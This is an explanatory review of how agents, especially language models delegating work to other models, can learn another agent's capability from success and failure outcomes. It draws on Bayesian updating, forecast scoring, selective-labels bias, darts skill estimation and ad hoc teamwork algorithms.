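# Does outcome feedback teach models to predict other agents' capabilities?

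## What does it mean to predict another agent's capability from outcomes?

AI agents increasingly work with or compete against other AI agents, so they have to judge what those agents can do. Suppose a strong language model in charge of a software project gives some of the coding tasks to a weaker, cheaper model and sees which results pass automated tests. The strong model would pass 90% of these tasks itself, while the weaker one passes 40%. After a hundred results, the strong model's forecasts for the weaker one might have settled near 40%, or they might still be near 90%, as if the two models were equally capable.

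Some AI agents already have to predict what other models can do. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) used AI agents to turn a body of mathematical physics into computer-checked proofs. An orchestrating agent chose a model tier for each task. If it misjudged what a tier could handle, the attempt either failed or cost more than it needed to.

The *predictor* is an agent that estimates the ability of another agent, the *target*. *Outcome feedback* is information about results that arrives after the event, such as a passed test or a lost game. *Projection* means estimating another agent's ability or knowledge from one's own, beyond what the evidence about that agent supports.

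### Capability as a probability

A target's *capability* is the probability that it succeeds at a task of a given kind when it tries. It has to be a probability because a language model given the same task twice may pass once and fail once. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a study of how reinforcement learning changes models' reasoning, gives each task its own success probability. If a model fails all 128 attempts at a task, its true success rate is very likely below about 2.3%, and under the study's definition the task is out of the model's reach.

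The probability belongs to a pair, a target and a task, and it shifts with conditions such as the prompt and the tools available. Averaging over tasks gives the target's *base rate*, its overall success rate with the differences between tasks ignored. Say the hundred delegated tasks were fifty small bug fixes, of which the weaker model passed 35, and fifty changes that cut across many files, of which it passed 5. Its base rate is 40%, a figure that describes neither kind of work. Real records look like this too. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DecisionBench*, a benchmark in which models can delegate parts of a task to one another, compiled pass rates by skill for eleven models. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 9 of 11 tasks that turned on following a domain's rules and 12 of 22 that involved very long inputs. (With counts that small, the true gap could be a good deal narrower or wider.)

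Even on a fixed set of tasks, two very different agents can have the same pass rate. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) illustrates this with a hypothetical model that attempts each of ten tasks four times. In one version, the model solves six tasks every time and the other four never. In another, it solves nine tasks some of the time but none every time. Both could have a pass rate of 60%, but a delegator should avoid giving the first model the four tasks it never solves, while with the second it would do better to assign every task and retry after a failure.

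Capability is also easy to confuse with other things that affect outcomes. The weaker model may fail a task because it lacked a fact, because it chose not to do part of the work, or because someone limited its effort by capping how long it could reason. In DecisionBench, the model that receives a sub-task sees only the text the delegator wrote, with none of the earlier conversation, so it may also fail because the delegator described the task badly. A predictor that attributes every failure to inability will underrate its partners.

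Predicting a target's next action is also different from predicting its capability. A club chess player can be sure of losing to a grandmaster without foreseeing any of the grandmaster's moves. Conversely, someone who notices that an opponent always opens with the same move can predict that move without knowing how good the opponent is.

### From outcomes to estimates to decisions

Outcome feedback is useful to the strong model only if the results change its estimate of the weaker model's capability and that estimate changes its behavior. For example, the strong model might delegate different tasks, check the work more or less closely, or change when it gives up on delegating and does the job itself.

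Experiments in which models predicted their own success show a failure at the first link. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) offered models nine coding contracts in a row. A success earned a dollar and a failure cost one, and the researchers chose tasks so that each model could solve about half. The models could see their earlier contracts and results. Every model, including GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, still went on overestimating its chances. Their decisions to accept or decline were roughly rational given the probabilities they stated, so the errors in those decisions came mainly from the overestimates.

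The same experiment shows why we should be cautious about inferring a model's estimates from its behaviour. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had cut its acceptance rate to about the ideal 50%, but its stated probability of success had fallen much less. Barkan and colleagues attribute the difference to risk aversion. Judged by its acceptances alone, the model would seem to have learned far more about its own ability than its forecasts showed.

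The best-known failure at the second link comes from rock, paper, scissors. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, had language models play a hundred rounds against an opponent that made the same move every time. Llama-2 70B Chat predicted that move correctly 92% of the time, but still scored 0.86 points a round less than the best possible play. Random play would have scored 1.0 less, and acting on its own predictions would have scored 0.12 less. Mixtral 8x7B did better but had the same problem. Riemer and colleagues call the ability to predict others *literal* theory of mind and the ability to adapt to them *functional* theory of mind. The models predicted an action rather than a capability, but the gap between estimate and decision is the same.

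Those models date from 2023, and the second link looks stronger in newer ones. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave nine models sixteen differently worded questions and decisions about each case, then tested whether a single inferred degree of belief could predict held-out answers. For the most capable models, it ranked answers correctly 80% to 95% of the time, against 50% by chance. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to acting at the probability threshold set in its instructions. Weaker models often required more certainty when the same choice was framed as a bet. This evidence is indirect, because all the decisions were one-off and none of the cases concerned another agent's skill, but it suggests that in current frontier models the first link is the more likely to fail.

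A better decision may not improve the final result. In Gao and colleagues' benchmark, some ways of describing the available models led delegators to choose the best one more often, but average task quality hardly changed, partly because delegation was rare.

Outcomes can change an estimate in two ways. In *in-context learning*, the results appear in the model's prompt and its weights stay fixed. *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025), for example, asked models to forecast which of six other models would answer each question correctly, and showed them the results after every round of 25 questions. *Training on outcomes* instead changes the weights, using rewards or labels derived from results. In the software project, whatever the strong model learns in context disappears when the session ends, unless someone saves it in notes. A change to its weights persists, but it also affects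 every later project, including those where the partner is a different model with different weaknesses. Success with one method is therefore little evidence that the other will work.

### Scoring a forecast

Forecasts need to be measured separately for calibration and discrimination. *Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If forecasts are well calibrated, the target passes about 70% of the tasks given a 70% chance. *Discrimination* is the ability to tell the tasks a target will pass from the ones it will fail. Researchers often measure it by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen passed task received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

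The *Brier score* is sensitive to both. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, where a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, so lower is better. For a target that succeeds 40% of the time, a predictor that always forecasts 0.9 can expect

0.4 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.6 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.004 + 0.486 = 0.49.

Always forecasting 0.4 gives an expected score of 0.4 × 0.36 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.24. In general, if the true probability is *p* and the forecast is *f*, the expected score is (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The first term is the predictor's error, and the second comes from chance, which no forecast can remove.

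So knowing the base rate halves the score, but a constant forecast of 0.4 doesn't help in deciding which tasks to delegate. Four possible predictors, given that 70% of small fixes and 10% of large changes passed, compare as follows.

| Predictor | Forecast, small fixes | Forecast, large changes | Expected Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projects its own success rate | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
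| Has learned the base rate | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Has learned both kinds of task | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| Ranks the tasks but is overconfident | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.81 |

The predictor in the bottom row discriminates as well as possible from the kind of task alone, but its Brier score is almost as bad as that of pure projection. Readers couldn't see this problem from AUROC alone, or the predictor's skill from average confidence alone.

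AUROC also depends on which attempts are compared. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) examines agents' confidence in their own success at simulated household tasks. In one set of runs with an untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct agent, confidence over all steps gave an AUROC of 0.88 for comparisons between tasks, but only 0.65 for telling successful from failed attempts at the same task. Counting the steps taken gave 0.75 for attempts at the same task. A delegator choosing which tasks to hand over needs the comparison between tasks. Confidence that tracks how an attempt is going is also useful, but it is available only after someone has been chosen to make the attempt.

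### Ad hoc teamwork, opponent modelling and theory of mind

*Ad hoc teamwork* is cooperation with unfamiliar teammates without coordinating in advance. The agent also cannot change how its teammates behave. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a drop-in football match among strangers, where players may take a fast teammate for a good striker before seeing them shoot. The survey treats modelling the teammates and selecting an action as separate subtasks, much like the two links above. Most systems try to infer a teammate's *type*, meaning its rule for choosing actions. Researchers usually assume, as part of the problem, that the teammate can contribute something useful.

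*Opponent modelling* means building a predictive model of another player from its behaviour. The name comes from early work on chess and similar games, but researchers now model partners this way too. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) defines such a model as a function that takes some of the interaction history and predicts a property of interest, such as the next action, a goal, a plan, or a broad class like "aggressive". Skill fits this definition but is seldom the main property predicted. It did matter in game playing, where the standard method planned against a flawless opponent, and researchers saw that a player could win more by knowing its real opponent's limitations.

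*Theory of mind* is the capacity to infer what others believe, know, want or intend, and to use it to predict them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer et al., 2026) describes the classic test, in which children are asked where a boy called Maxi will look for his chocolate after his mother moves it to another cupboard while he is out. In the original study, no child aged three to four answered correctly, compared with 86% of those aged six to nine. A child who points to the new cupboard is projecting their own knowledge onto Maxi. However, the test only requires children to infer what Maxi knows, not to judge how good he is at finding things.

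### Learning, projection and the cases between

If outcome feedback teaches the strong model to predict the weaker one's capability, its forecasts should move towards 70% for small fixes and 10% for large changes, at the rate given by Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities on evidence. The strong model could reasonably start at 90%, because without other evidence its own ability is a sensible first guess about a similar agent. Under the rival hypothesis, persistent projection, the forecasts stay tied to the predictor's own ability even after the results have shown that guess to be wrong.

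High forecasts alone do not establish projection. A model that is optimistic about every agent would also forecast 90%, even if its own pass rate were 50%. Establishing projection requires tests designed to check whether estimates of the same target rise and fall with the predictor's own ability.

Mixtures are possible, and may be more common than either pure case. The strong model might learn the base rate and forecast 40% for every task. Its forecast might fall from 90% to 70% and stay there. It might learn to predict one weak model well, then start again at 90% with the next. It might also stop delegating large changes while its stated forecast for them stays at 90%, which would look like learning if we checked only its delegations but like projection if we checked only its forecasts.

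## How much can successes and failures reveal about an agent's ability?

To judge how well a language model learned from outcomes, we need to know how much it could have learned from them. We can find this by comparing it with an ideal learner that applies Bayes' rule exactly. If ten results would lower the ideal learner's estimate only from 90% to 65%, a language model whose estimate also moves from 90% to 65% has made full use of them.

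### Counting passes and failures

In the simplest case, every task is equally hard and the target's capability, *p*, stays fixed. The probability of a particular sequence with *s* successes and *f* failures is then *p*ˢ(1 − *p*)ᶠ. Because the predictor doesn't know *p*, it begins with a *prior*, a distribution over the values *p* might have. A convenient choice is the Beta distribution, Beta(*a*, *b*), which has a density proportional to *p*ᵃ⁻¹(1 − *p*)ᵇ⁻¹ and a mean of *a*/(*a* + *b*). Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of the record. The product is proportional to *p*ᵃ⁺ˢ⁻¹(1 − *p*)ᵇ⁺ᶠ⁻¹, which is the density of Beta(*a* + *s*, *b* + *f*). Learning therefore comes down to counting, and the new estimate is

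(*a* + *s*) / (*a* + *b* + *s* + *f*).

The prior has the same effect on the estimate as *a* earlier successes and *b* earlier failures. The larger *a* + *b* is, the more real results it takes to move the estimate.

Projection affects the estimate through the choice of prior. Suppose the strong model in the delegation example, which passes 90% of tasks itself, starts with a Beta(9, 1) prior for a weaker model that passes 40%. It behaves as if it had already seen the weaker model pass nine tasks and fail one. If the weaker model then passes exactly 40% of the observed tasks, the strong model's estimate is 13/20 = 0.65 after 10 tasks, 0.48 after 50 and 0.45 after 100. The error after *n* tasks is 5/(10 + *n*), so it falls from 50 percentage points to 25 after 10 tasks and to 5 after 90.

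| Prior | Start | After 10 tasks | After 50 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), every capability equally likely | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Beta(9, 1) | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Beta(90, 10) | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Beta(9000, 1000) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

All four learners obey Bayes' rule, so a model whose estimates change slowly isn't necessarily ignoring results. A strong prior can produce the same pattern for a while. In the contract experiment by Barkan and colleagues, for example, models had seen at most eight of their own results before the ninth decision. A learner that started from Beta(9, 1) and saw four successes and four failures would still estimate its chance of success at 13/18, or 0.72. It would overestimate because of its prior, even though it updated correctly.

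The posterior also shows how unsure the learner should be. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends this calculation, starting from Beta(1, 1), for small tests of language models. The usual shortcut treats the average score as normally distributed. In the paper's simulations with 100 questions, the shortcut's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. After five passes out of five, the shortcut gives an interval of zero width at 100%, while the Beta calculation gives a range from 54% to nearly 100%. Under either method, estimating a 40% pass rate to within five percentage points takes about 370 results.

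### When is one's own ability a good first guess?

The psychologist Robyn Dawes (1999) pointed out that a single observation is valid evidence about a base rate, and that researchers had labelled this inference a "false consensus effect" when the observation was about the person making it. If a predictor starts with a Beta(1, 1) prior for the share of agents that can do a task, and knows only that it can do the task itself, its estimate should rise to two thirds. So when a predictor has no other evidence, a correlation between its forecasts and its own ability is not a sign of error. Guessing from its own ability works even better when the target is a copy of the same model.

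A predictor makes an error when it treats certainty about its own ability as certainty about the target's. A model with 10,000 results of its own could estimate its pass rate at 90% with little uncertainty. If it used the same distribution for a partner, it would start from Beta(9000, 1000), and a hundred of the partner's results would hardly change the estimate. The strength of the prior should depend on how much agents differ from one another, which the predictor cannot learn from its own record, however long.

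Records of other agents can help estimate an agent's ability when its own record is short. Haugh and Wang (2024), in *An Empirical Bayes Approach for Estimating Skill Models for Professional Darts Players*, studied the top 16 players of the 2019 season. Success rates at double 20, the double they aimed at most, ranged from 27% to 47%, partly by chance. Data on less popular targets was sparse, with only 1,866 throws across all players at the ten odd-numbered doubles. Haugh and Wang fitted a prior to the whole group, using a version of the Beta distribution for more than two outcomes, and then updated it with each player's throws. The resulting forecasts had better Brier scores than those of simpler models. A delegator that has worked with a dozen small models could likewise use their typical pass rate as its first estimate for the thirteenth. If the dozen passed about 40% of their tasks and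 the delegator still starts the next one at 90%, lack of evidence no longer explains the high estimate.

Sometimes the members of a group differ so little in ability that their results barely distinguish them. *Putting Skill as Nearly Indistinguishable from Noise* (2025) estimated professional golfers' skill at driving, approach play and putting separately, by combining each golfer's results with the average and spread of the whole tour. It found hardly any signal in the putting results, so the best forecast for most golfers' putting is close to the tour average, even if the forecaster has watched them carefully.

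### Taking difficulty into account

So far every task has been equally hard. The *Rasch model*, which comes from educational testing, drops that assumption by giving each agent an ability and each task a difficulty on the same scale:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty))).

The scale is in log-odds. A student whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly, according to *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026), which used the model to build a test. Researchers now apply the model to AI systems too. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) treated many language models as the test-takers and estimated their abilities together with the questions' difficulty.

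Suppose a predictor wants to know whether a target has ability 0 or ability 2.

| Result | Probability at ability 0 | Probability at ability 2 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails a task of difficulty 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 1.8 to 1 for the weaker |
| Fails a task of difficulty −2 | 0.12 | 0.018 | 6.6 to 1 for the weaker |
| Passes a task of difficulty 2 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 4.2 to 1 for the stronger |
| Passes a task of difficulty −2 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 1.1 to 1 for the stronger |

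Failing the easy task is much stronger evidence of weakness than failing the hard one, so a learner that only counts failures loses information. But even the weaker agent rarely fails easy tasks. If the target has ability 0, ten tasks of difficulty −2 typically move a predictor from even odds to about 4 to 1 in favor of the right answer. Ten tasks of difficulty 2 move it to about 27 to 1, and ten tasks of difficulty 1, halfway between the two abilities, move it to about 100 to 1.

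Under the Rasch model, a strong model can also legitimately use its own sense of which tasks are hard to predict a weaker model's results. Suppose the strong model passes 90% of tasks at some difficulty and the weaker one passes 40%, a gap of 2.6 on the log-odds scale. The strong model only needs to learn this gap from outcomes, and can then forecast every task by subtracting 2.6 from its own log-odds of success. Where it gives itself a 99% chance, it should give the weaker model 88%, and where it gives itself 70%, it should give the weaker model 15%.

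This works only if the same tasks are hard for both models. If the strong model passes 90% of small fixes and 90% of large changes, while the weaker one passes 70% and 10%, the gap in log-odds is 1.4 for small fixes and 4.4 for large changes, so no single number fits both. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) notes that language models differ systematically in which questions they do relatively well on. Its method places models and questions in a shared space and lets the distance between them affect the chance of success. This extra flexibility requires estimating more quantities, and so collecting more results.

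### What a record of results leaves open

Some questions about an agent's ability can't be answered by recording more successes and failures, because different explanations predict exactly the same results. One model might be capable of 80% of its tasks but try on only half of them, while another might always try but be capable of only 40%. Both pass 40% of their tasks, so after a million results a learner would be certain of the pass rate but still not know which model it was observing. To find out, it would have to change something, such as the reward for success, and see whether the pass rate rises.

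Outside help also makes it hard to judge an agent's ability from its successes and failures. *Skill Use or Skill Theater?* (2026) studied language agents that received packaged guidance, which developers call a "skill". It measured reliance by deleting the guidance and checking whether the agent's decision changed, which it did in 34% of 3,600 runs on logic problems. A check for explicit credit to the guidance flagged 95% of runs, but the agent had relied on the guidance in only 32% of those. Three other signs visible in a single run were no better at detecting reliance. If the transcript doesn't show whether the guidance mattered, knowing only that the agent passed won't either. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026), a review of such tools, likewise separates observed use from the change in outcome when someone intervenes.

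When agents work together, their joint success rate alone doesn't determine each agent's capability. If a job succeeds only when both A and B do their parts, and their successes are independent, a 40% success rate could mean capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, or 0.4 and 1. Results from different pairings can show which is right. If A and B together succeed 40% of the time, A and C 72%, and B and C 45%, then A's capability squared is 0.40 × 0.72 / 0.45 = 0.64, so A's capability is 0.8, B's is 0.5 and C's is 0.9. A predictor with results from only one fixed team can't do this calculation.

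Finally, a run of failures may mean that the target has changed, perhaps because a provider updated the model behind it, or only that the target was unlucky. Suppose a target with a 40% pass rate has a 1% chance of having dropped to 10%. Each failure is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 times as likely if it dropped. Five failures in a row therefore raise the probability of a drop only to 7%, ten raise it to 37% and fifteen to 82%. The Beta learner doesn't consider this possibility, because it assumes a fixed capability. If its estimate were 0.45 after 100 results, twenty straight failures would lower it to 0.38. Giving old results less weight would make the estimate adjust faster after a change, but make it less accurate when nothing has changed.

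### Learning only about chosen partners

A predictor that chooses its partners sees outcomes only for the partners it chose. Statisticians call outcomes that appear only after a particular decision *selective labels*. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives the example of hiring, where an employer sees job performance only for the candidates it hired. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes a long-standing version of the problem in medicine, where estimates of a test's accuracy go wrong if doctors establish the true diagnosis only for patients they selected for further examination.

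The resulting bias is toward underestimating the target, because delegators who overrate it keep using it and correct their estimates, while those who give up on it get no more evidence. Suppose a target passes 60% of its tasks, and delegators starting from Beta(1, 1) each give it two tasks and abandon it if it fails both. About 16% of them will abandon it, and their estimates will stay at 0.25. The rest will continue and end up with estimates near 0.60.

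*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that the bias persists even when a bad start reduces later contact without ending it. In one example, learners observe two payoffs from a source with a true average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. They take ten more if the first two average above zero, and one more otherwise. The learners' final averages have a mean of −0.141, and 58.7% of them are below zero. The mean is negative because ten further payoffs dilute a lucky start much more than one further payoff dilutes an unlucky start.

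Even among Bayesian learners, most can end up with beliefs below the prior average. This happens if payoffs and prior are both normally distributed and better first impressions lead to more sampling. A minority end up further above the average, balancing the rest. Denrell proves that the average final belief across all Bayesian learners equals the prior average, so there is no bias in that sense. Therefore, if most language models in an experiment underrated their partners, that would not prove they updated badly. A fair test would compare each model's belief with what an ideal learner would believe after seeing the same results.

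Denrell (2005), in *Why Most People Disapprove of Me*, used the same mechanism to explain why bad first impressions of people outlast good ones. The evidence from people is mixed, though. *The road not taken* (2026) found signs of a lasting bias in an experiment with unpleasant outcomes, but none in one with pleasant outcomes.

When a model projects its own ability onto a partner, outcome feedback is therefore more likely to correct an overestimate than an underestimate. A strong model that overrates a weak partner will keep delegating to it and seeing it fail, which gives the model evidence of its mistake. A weak model that assumes a strong partner is as limited as itself may never delegate to it, and so may never see evidence of the partner's ability. Any language model that sees results only from the peers it chose to rely on has the same problem. Giving every partner an occasional task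 at random would fix this, but some tasks would go to partners poorly suited to them.

Randomness helps less with someone else's existing records. If an earlier orchestrator gave the weaker model only the tasks that looked easy, the logged pass rate will be too high. A learner can correct for task information in the log, but *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) explains that it can't correct for information that the decision-maker used and the learner can't see.

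### Telling poor aim from a poor choice of target

A delegator that reads the failed code can learn more than one that sees only a failed test. Research on simulated darts shows how much such detail can add. *Estimating Agent Skill in Continuous Action Domains* (Archibald and Nieves-Rivera, 2024) divides a player's ability into *execution skill*, which is how precisely the player hits the point it aims at, and *decision-making skill*, which is how good its chosen targets are. Execution skill is measured by the standard deviation of the player's error in millimetres. The observer sees the board and where each dart lands but never the intended target. The simulation shuffles the scores around the board before every throw, so the player must choose a target again each time.

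A dart in a low-scoring area could be a bad throw at a good target or a good throw at a bad one. The two can be separated because the best target depends on the player's precision. An accurate player should aim at a small, valuable region, while an erratic one should aim where near misses also score well. Archibald and Nieves-Rivera's method, JEEDS, considers many combinations of a precision σ and a rationality λ. For each combination, it calculates the expected score, *V*, of every target for a player with that precision. It assumes that the player picks a target with probability proportional to exp(λ*V*), so λ = 0 means choosing at random and a large λ means nearly always choosing the best. It then multiplies the probability of choosing each target by the probability that a dart aimed there would land where this one did, and adds up the results over all targets. It uses Bayes' rule to turn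 these sums into updated probabilities for every combination. Ad hoc teamwork systems that infer a teammate's type weigh their candidate types in much the same way. Over many boards, a player with poor aim scatters darts around sensible targets, while a player who chooses poorly clusters them near spots that no sensible player of that precision would aim at.

The players' true precision ranged from 3 to about 150 mm. After 1,000 throws by players who chose imperfectly, JEEDS estimated precision with a mean squared error of 33, or a typical error of about 6 mm. A method that used only the scores and assumed perfect choices had a mean squared error of 701, or about 26 mm, because it treated the effects of bad choices as bad aim. For players who did choose perfectly, the score-only method was slightly better, with a mean squared error of 18 against 26 for JEEDS. A variant of JEEDS that estimated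 aim and choice skill separately did almost as badly as the score-only method when players chose imperfectly, so the gain depends on tracking the two skills together.

Even this richer evidence is less reliable when an agent is unwilling to show its ability. Some players in the study tried to hide their precision by giving up some expected score and aiming as far as possible from the best target, and JEEDS's mean squared error rose to 222 against them. JEEDS's estimates of decision-making skill were also very inaccurate when darts scattered by more than about 100 mm, because poor aim hides poor choices of target.

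Asking players where they were aiming may not solve the problem. Sandholtz, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Stated, Realized, and Optimal Aiming Strategies for the Tennis Serve*, had eight college players choose their own targets, which an assistant marked on the court with tape. Their 567 serves often centred somewhere else, and in 57 of 64 combinations of player, serve and region, the stated target was closer to the lines than the centre of the actual serves was.

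JEEDS assumes that errors are equally large in every direction and that skill never changes. A second study, *Approximate Estimation of High-dimension Execution Skill for Dynamic Agents in Continuous Domains* (Nieves-Rivera and Archibald, 2024), dropped both assumptions by using a *particle filter*. Each of 1,000 particles is a guess at the player's horizontal and vertical scatter, the correlation between them, and the player's rationality. The filter starts with random guesses. After each throw, it multiplies every particle's weight by the probability that such a player would have landed the dart where it did. From time to time it draws a new set of particles, 90% of them copied from the old set in proportion to their weights and the rest random. It also shifts every particle slightly so that the copies cover nearby possibilities. The estimate is the weighted average of the particles.

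Nieves-Rivera and Archibald scored each method's estimates with the Jeffreys divergence, which measures how far the estimated pattern of errors is from the true one and is zero when they match. After 100 throws, the particle filter averaged between 1 and 2, while JEEDS averaged about 9 for players who chose perfectly and 12 to 15 for the others. Both methods ended below 2 for the 14% of players whose scatter was roughly equal in every direction, so the improvement came almost entirely from players whose scatter was uneven.

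The particle filter is also better at distinguishing a change in a player's precision from bad luck. When precision changed abruptly partway through, the filter's error jumped and then quickly fell, whereas JEEDS never fully recovered. Gradual change was harder to track. For players whose precision drifted with every throw, the filter's error rose above 5 and was still growing at the hundredth throw.

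## How do ad hoc teamwork systems estimate a teammate's skill?

An ad hoc agent has to start working with its teammate before it knows what the teammate can do. Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, note that most systems avoid this problem by assuming that the agent already knows its teammate's capabilities. One of the simplest partner models they describe predicts that the teammate will do whatever the agent would do. This builds in projection by assuming that both agents have the same abilities and strategy.

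### Weighing a library of possible teammates

The usual alternative starts with a library of types, each of which gives a probability for every action a teammate might take in a given situation. The agent watches what its teammate does, updates the probability of each type, and then chooses the action with the best expected payoff. The standard example is Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination (HBA), by Albrecht and Ramamoorthy. *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination* (2015) builds it from John Harsanyi's theory of games in which players don't know each other's types and Richard Bellman's equation for planning ahead. HBA's beliefs follow Bayes' rule:

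P(type | actions) ∝ P(type) × P(action 1 | type) × P(action 2 | type) × …

Suppose a warehouse robot assigns equal probability to three possible types of new teammate. The first type steps towards the nearest box 80% of the time, the second heads for a different box and does so 20% of the time, and the third wanders at random and does so 25% of the time. The teammate then takes three steps towards the nearest box. The likelihoods are 0.8³ = 0.512, 0.2³ = 0.008 and 0.25³ = 0.016, so the first type now has a probability of 96%. Averaged over all three types, the chance that the next step is also towards that box is 77%. If joining the teammate earns 1 point when it takes that step and nothing otherwise, joining is worth 0.77 points on average, which is better than a certain half point for carrying a small box alone. HBA does the same calculation over longer sequences of future actions. *On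 Convergence and Optimality of Best-Response Learning with Policy Types* (2019) explains that these sequences could go on forever, so in practice implementations stop after some number of steps or sample possible futures.

HBA relies on its user to supply the types, whereas PLASTIC (Barrett et al., 2017) gets them from earlier teams. *Leave It Better Than Found* (2026) summarises PLASTIC's two versions. PLASTIC-Model learns models of past teammates and uses them to plan its actions. PLASTIC-Policy learns a library of ways to cooperate and picks the one that best fits the behaviour it sees. The original framework needed to observe both its teammates' actions and the full state of the environment, but *RecBayes* (2025) lists extensions that work without one or the other.

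Neither system estimates skill separately from the rest of a teammate's behaviour. In the warehouse, a strong robot and a weak one that both head for the nearest box look identical until they try to lift it. The observer could be 96% sure of its teammate's type and still know nothing about what that teammate can carry. The algorithm in *Assisting Unknown Teammates in Unknown Tasks* (Ribeiro and Sardinha, 2022) infers which task the teammates are doing, without seeing their actions or any reward, but it does not estimate how well they can do it.

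### Treating skill as a hidden number

A library of teammate types could include skill by storing a weak, a middling and a strong copy of every type, but the extra copies soon require a lot of computation. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015) suggested giving types adjustable parameters, and noted that this would require a way to infer the parameters from behaviour. *Reasoning about Hypothetical Agent Behaviours and their Parameters* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) developed such a method and tested it on *level-based foraging*, a grid game in which a team collects items. Every agent and item has a level between 0 and 1. Agents next to an item can collect it if they all try to load it at the same time and their levels add up to at least the item's level. Each teammate also has a limited field of view, whose radius and angle are hidden.

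The method sees only the teammate's actions, so it can learn about skill only if skill affects what the teammate chooses to do. Skill affects the choices of two of the four teammate types in the library. One type goes for the highest-level item below its own level or, if no visible item is that easy, for the highest-level item of all. If it sees items at levels 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 and heads for the 0.5 item, its own level is between 0.5 and 0.7. If it heads for the 0.7 item, its level is either above 0.7 or below 0.3. The second type follows teammates, preferring those with a higher level than its own. The other two types go for the furthest visible item or follow the furthest teammate regardless of skill, so the method can't learn their level from their choices.

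Inferring a teammate's skill from the work it takes on also depends on the teammate judging its own skill accurately. The simulated foragers do, but the language models in Barkan and colleagues' contract experiment overestimated their ability, so an observer who inferred it from the work they accepted would have overestimated it too.

For each type, the method keeps an estimate of the three parameters. After every action it asks how probable that action would have been under different parameter values, revises the estimates, and then updates the probabilities of the types as HBA does. Albrecht and Stone compared three ways of revising the estimates:

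- Approximate gradient ascent moves the estimate in the direction that makes the latest action more probable. It keeps no other memory of earlier actions.
- Approximate Bayesian updating keeps a distribution over each parameter. It calculates the latest action's probability at five parameter values, fits a curve through them, and multiplies the curve by the existing distribution.
- Exact global optimisation searches for the combination of parameters that best explains all the actions so far.

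They ran 500 games on a 10 × 10 grid with one teammate and 500 on a 15 × 15 grid with two. An agent given the correct parameters for the true type, but not told which type was true, collected everything in time in 98% of the smaller games and 79% of the larger ones. An agent given fixed random parameters did so in 71% and 41%. The two agents took almost the same time in games that both finished. The difference came from games in which wrong predictions trapped the agent in a loop, such as waiting forever beside a heavy item for a teammate that couldn't see it.

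Wrong parameters also led the agent to the wrong type. By the end of the smaller games, the agent with correct parameters gave the true type an average probability of 0.975. The average was 0.31 with random parameters and with gradient ascent, 0.40 with Bayesian updating, and 0.48 with global optimisation. Global optimisation reached 0.57 when it tried 50 combinations instead of 10. But with every method, the type the agent thought most likely ended up with an average probability above 0.9, so the agents were often confident about the wrong type.

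Of the three methods, global optimisation completed the most games, even though its average parameter error was substantially larger than Bayesian updating's. Albrecht and Stone found that it more often got the *combination* of parameters right, which good plans often depended on. Gradient ascent's errors grew over time, partly because the likelihood often had several peaks, as in the example where very strong and very weak foragers choose the same item.

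### Learning from completed tasks

A teammate acts at every step, but many of its actions are uninformative. *On-line estimators for ad-hoc task execution* (Shafipour Yourdshahi, do Carmo Alves and colleagues, 2022) uses completed tasks as evidence instead. Its algorithm, OEATE, keeps a set of *estimators* for each teammate and each type that teammate might be. An estimator is one guess at the teammate's parameters, plus the task a teammate with those parameters would choose next. When the teammate finishes a task, OEATE checks which estimators predicted it.

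In the paper's worked example, a type 1 teammate goes for the nearest small item if its first parameter is below 0.5 and for the furthest small item otherwise, while a type 2 teammate goes for a big item. The teammate collects the nearest small item. Of the five type 1 estimators, only the two with first parameters of 0.4 and 0.2 predicted this. OEATE discards the other three and all five type 2 estimators. It fills two of the empty type 1 places by recombining the parameters of the successful estimators, and the third at random. It then sets each type's probability to that type's share of the successful predictions, weighted by how many steps in advance they were made. Type 1 now has a probability of 1 because only type 1 estimators predicted correctly.

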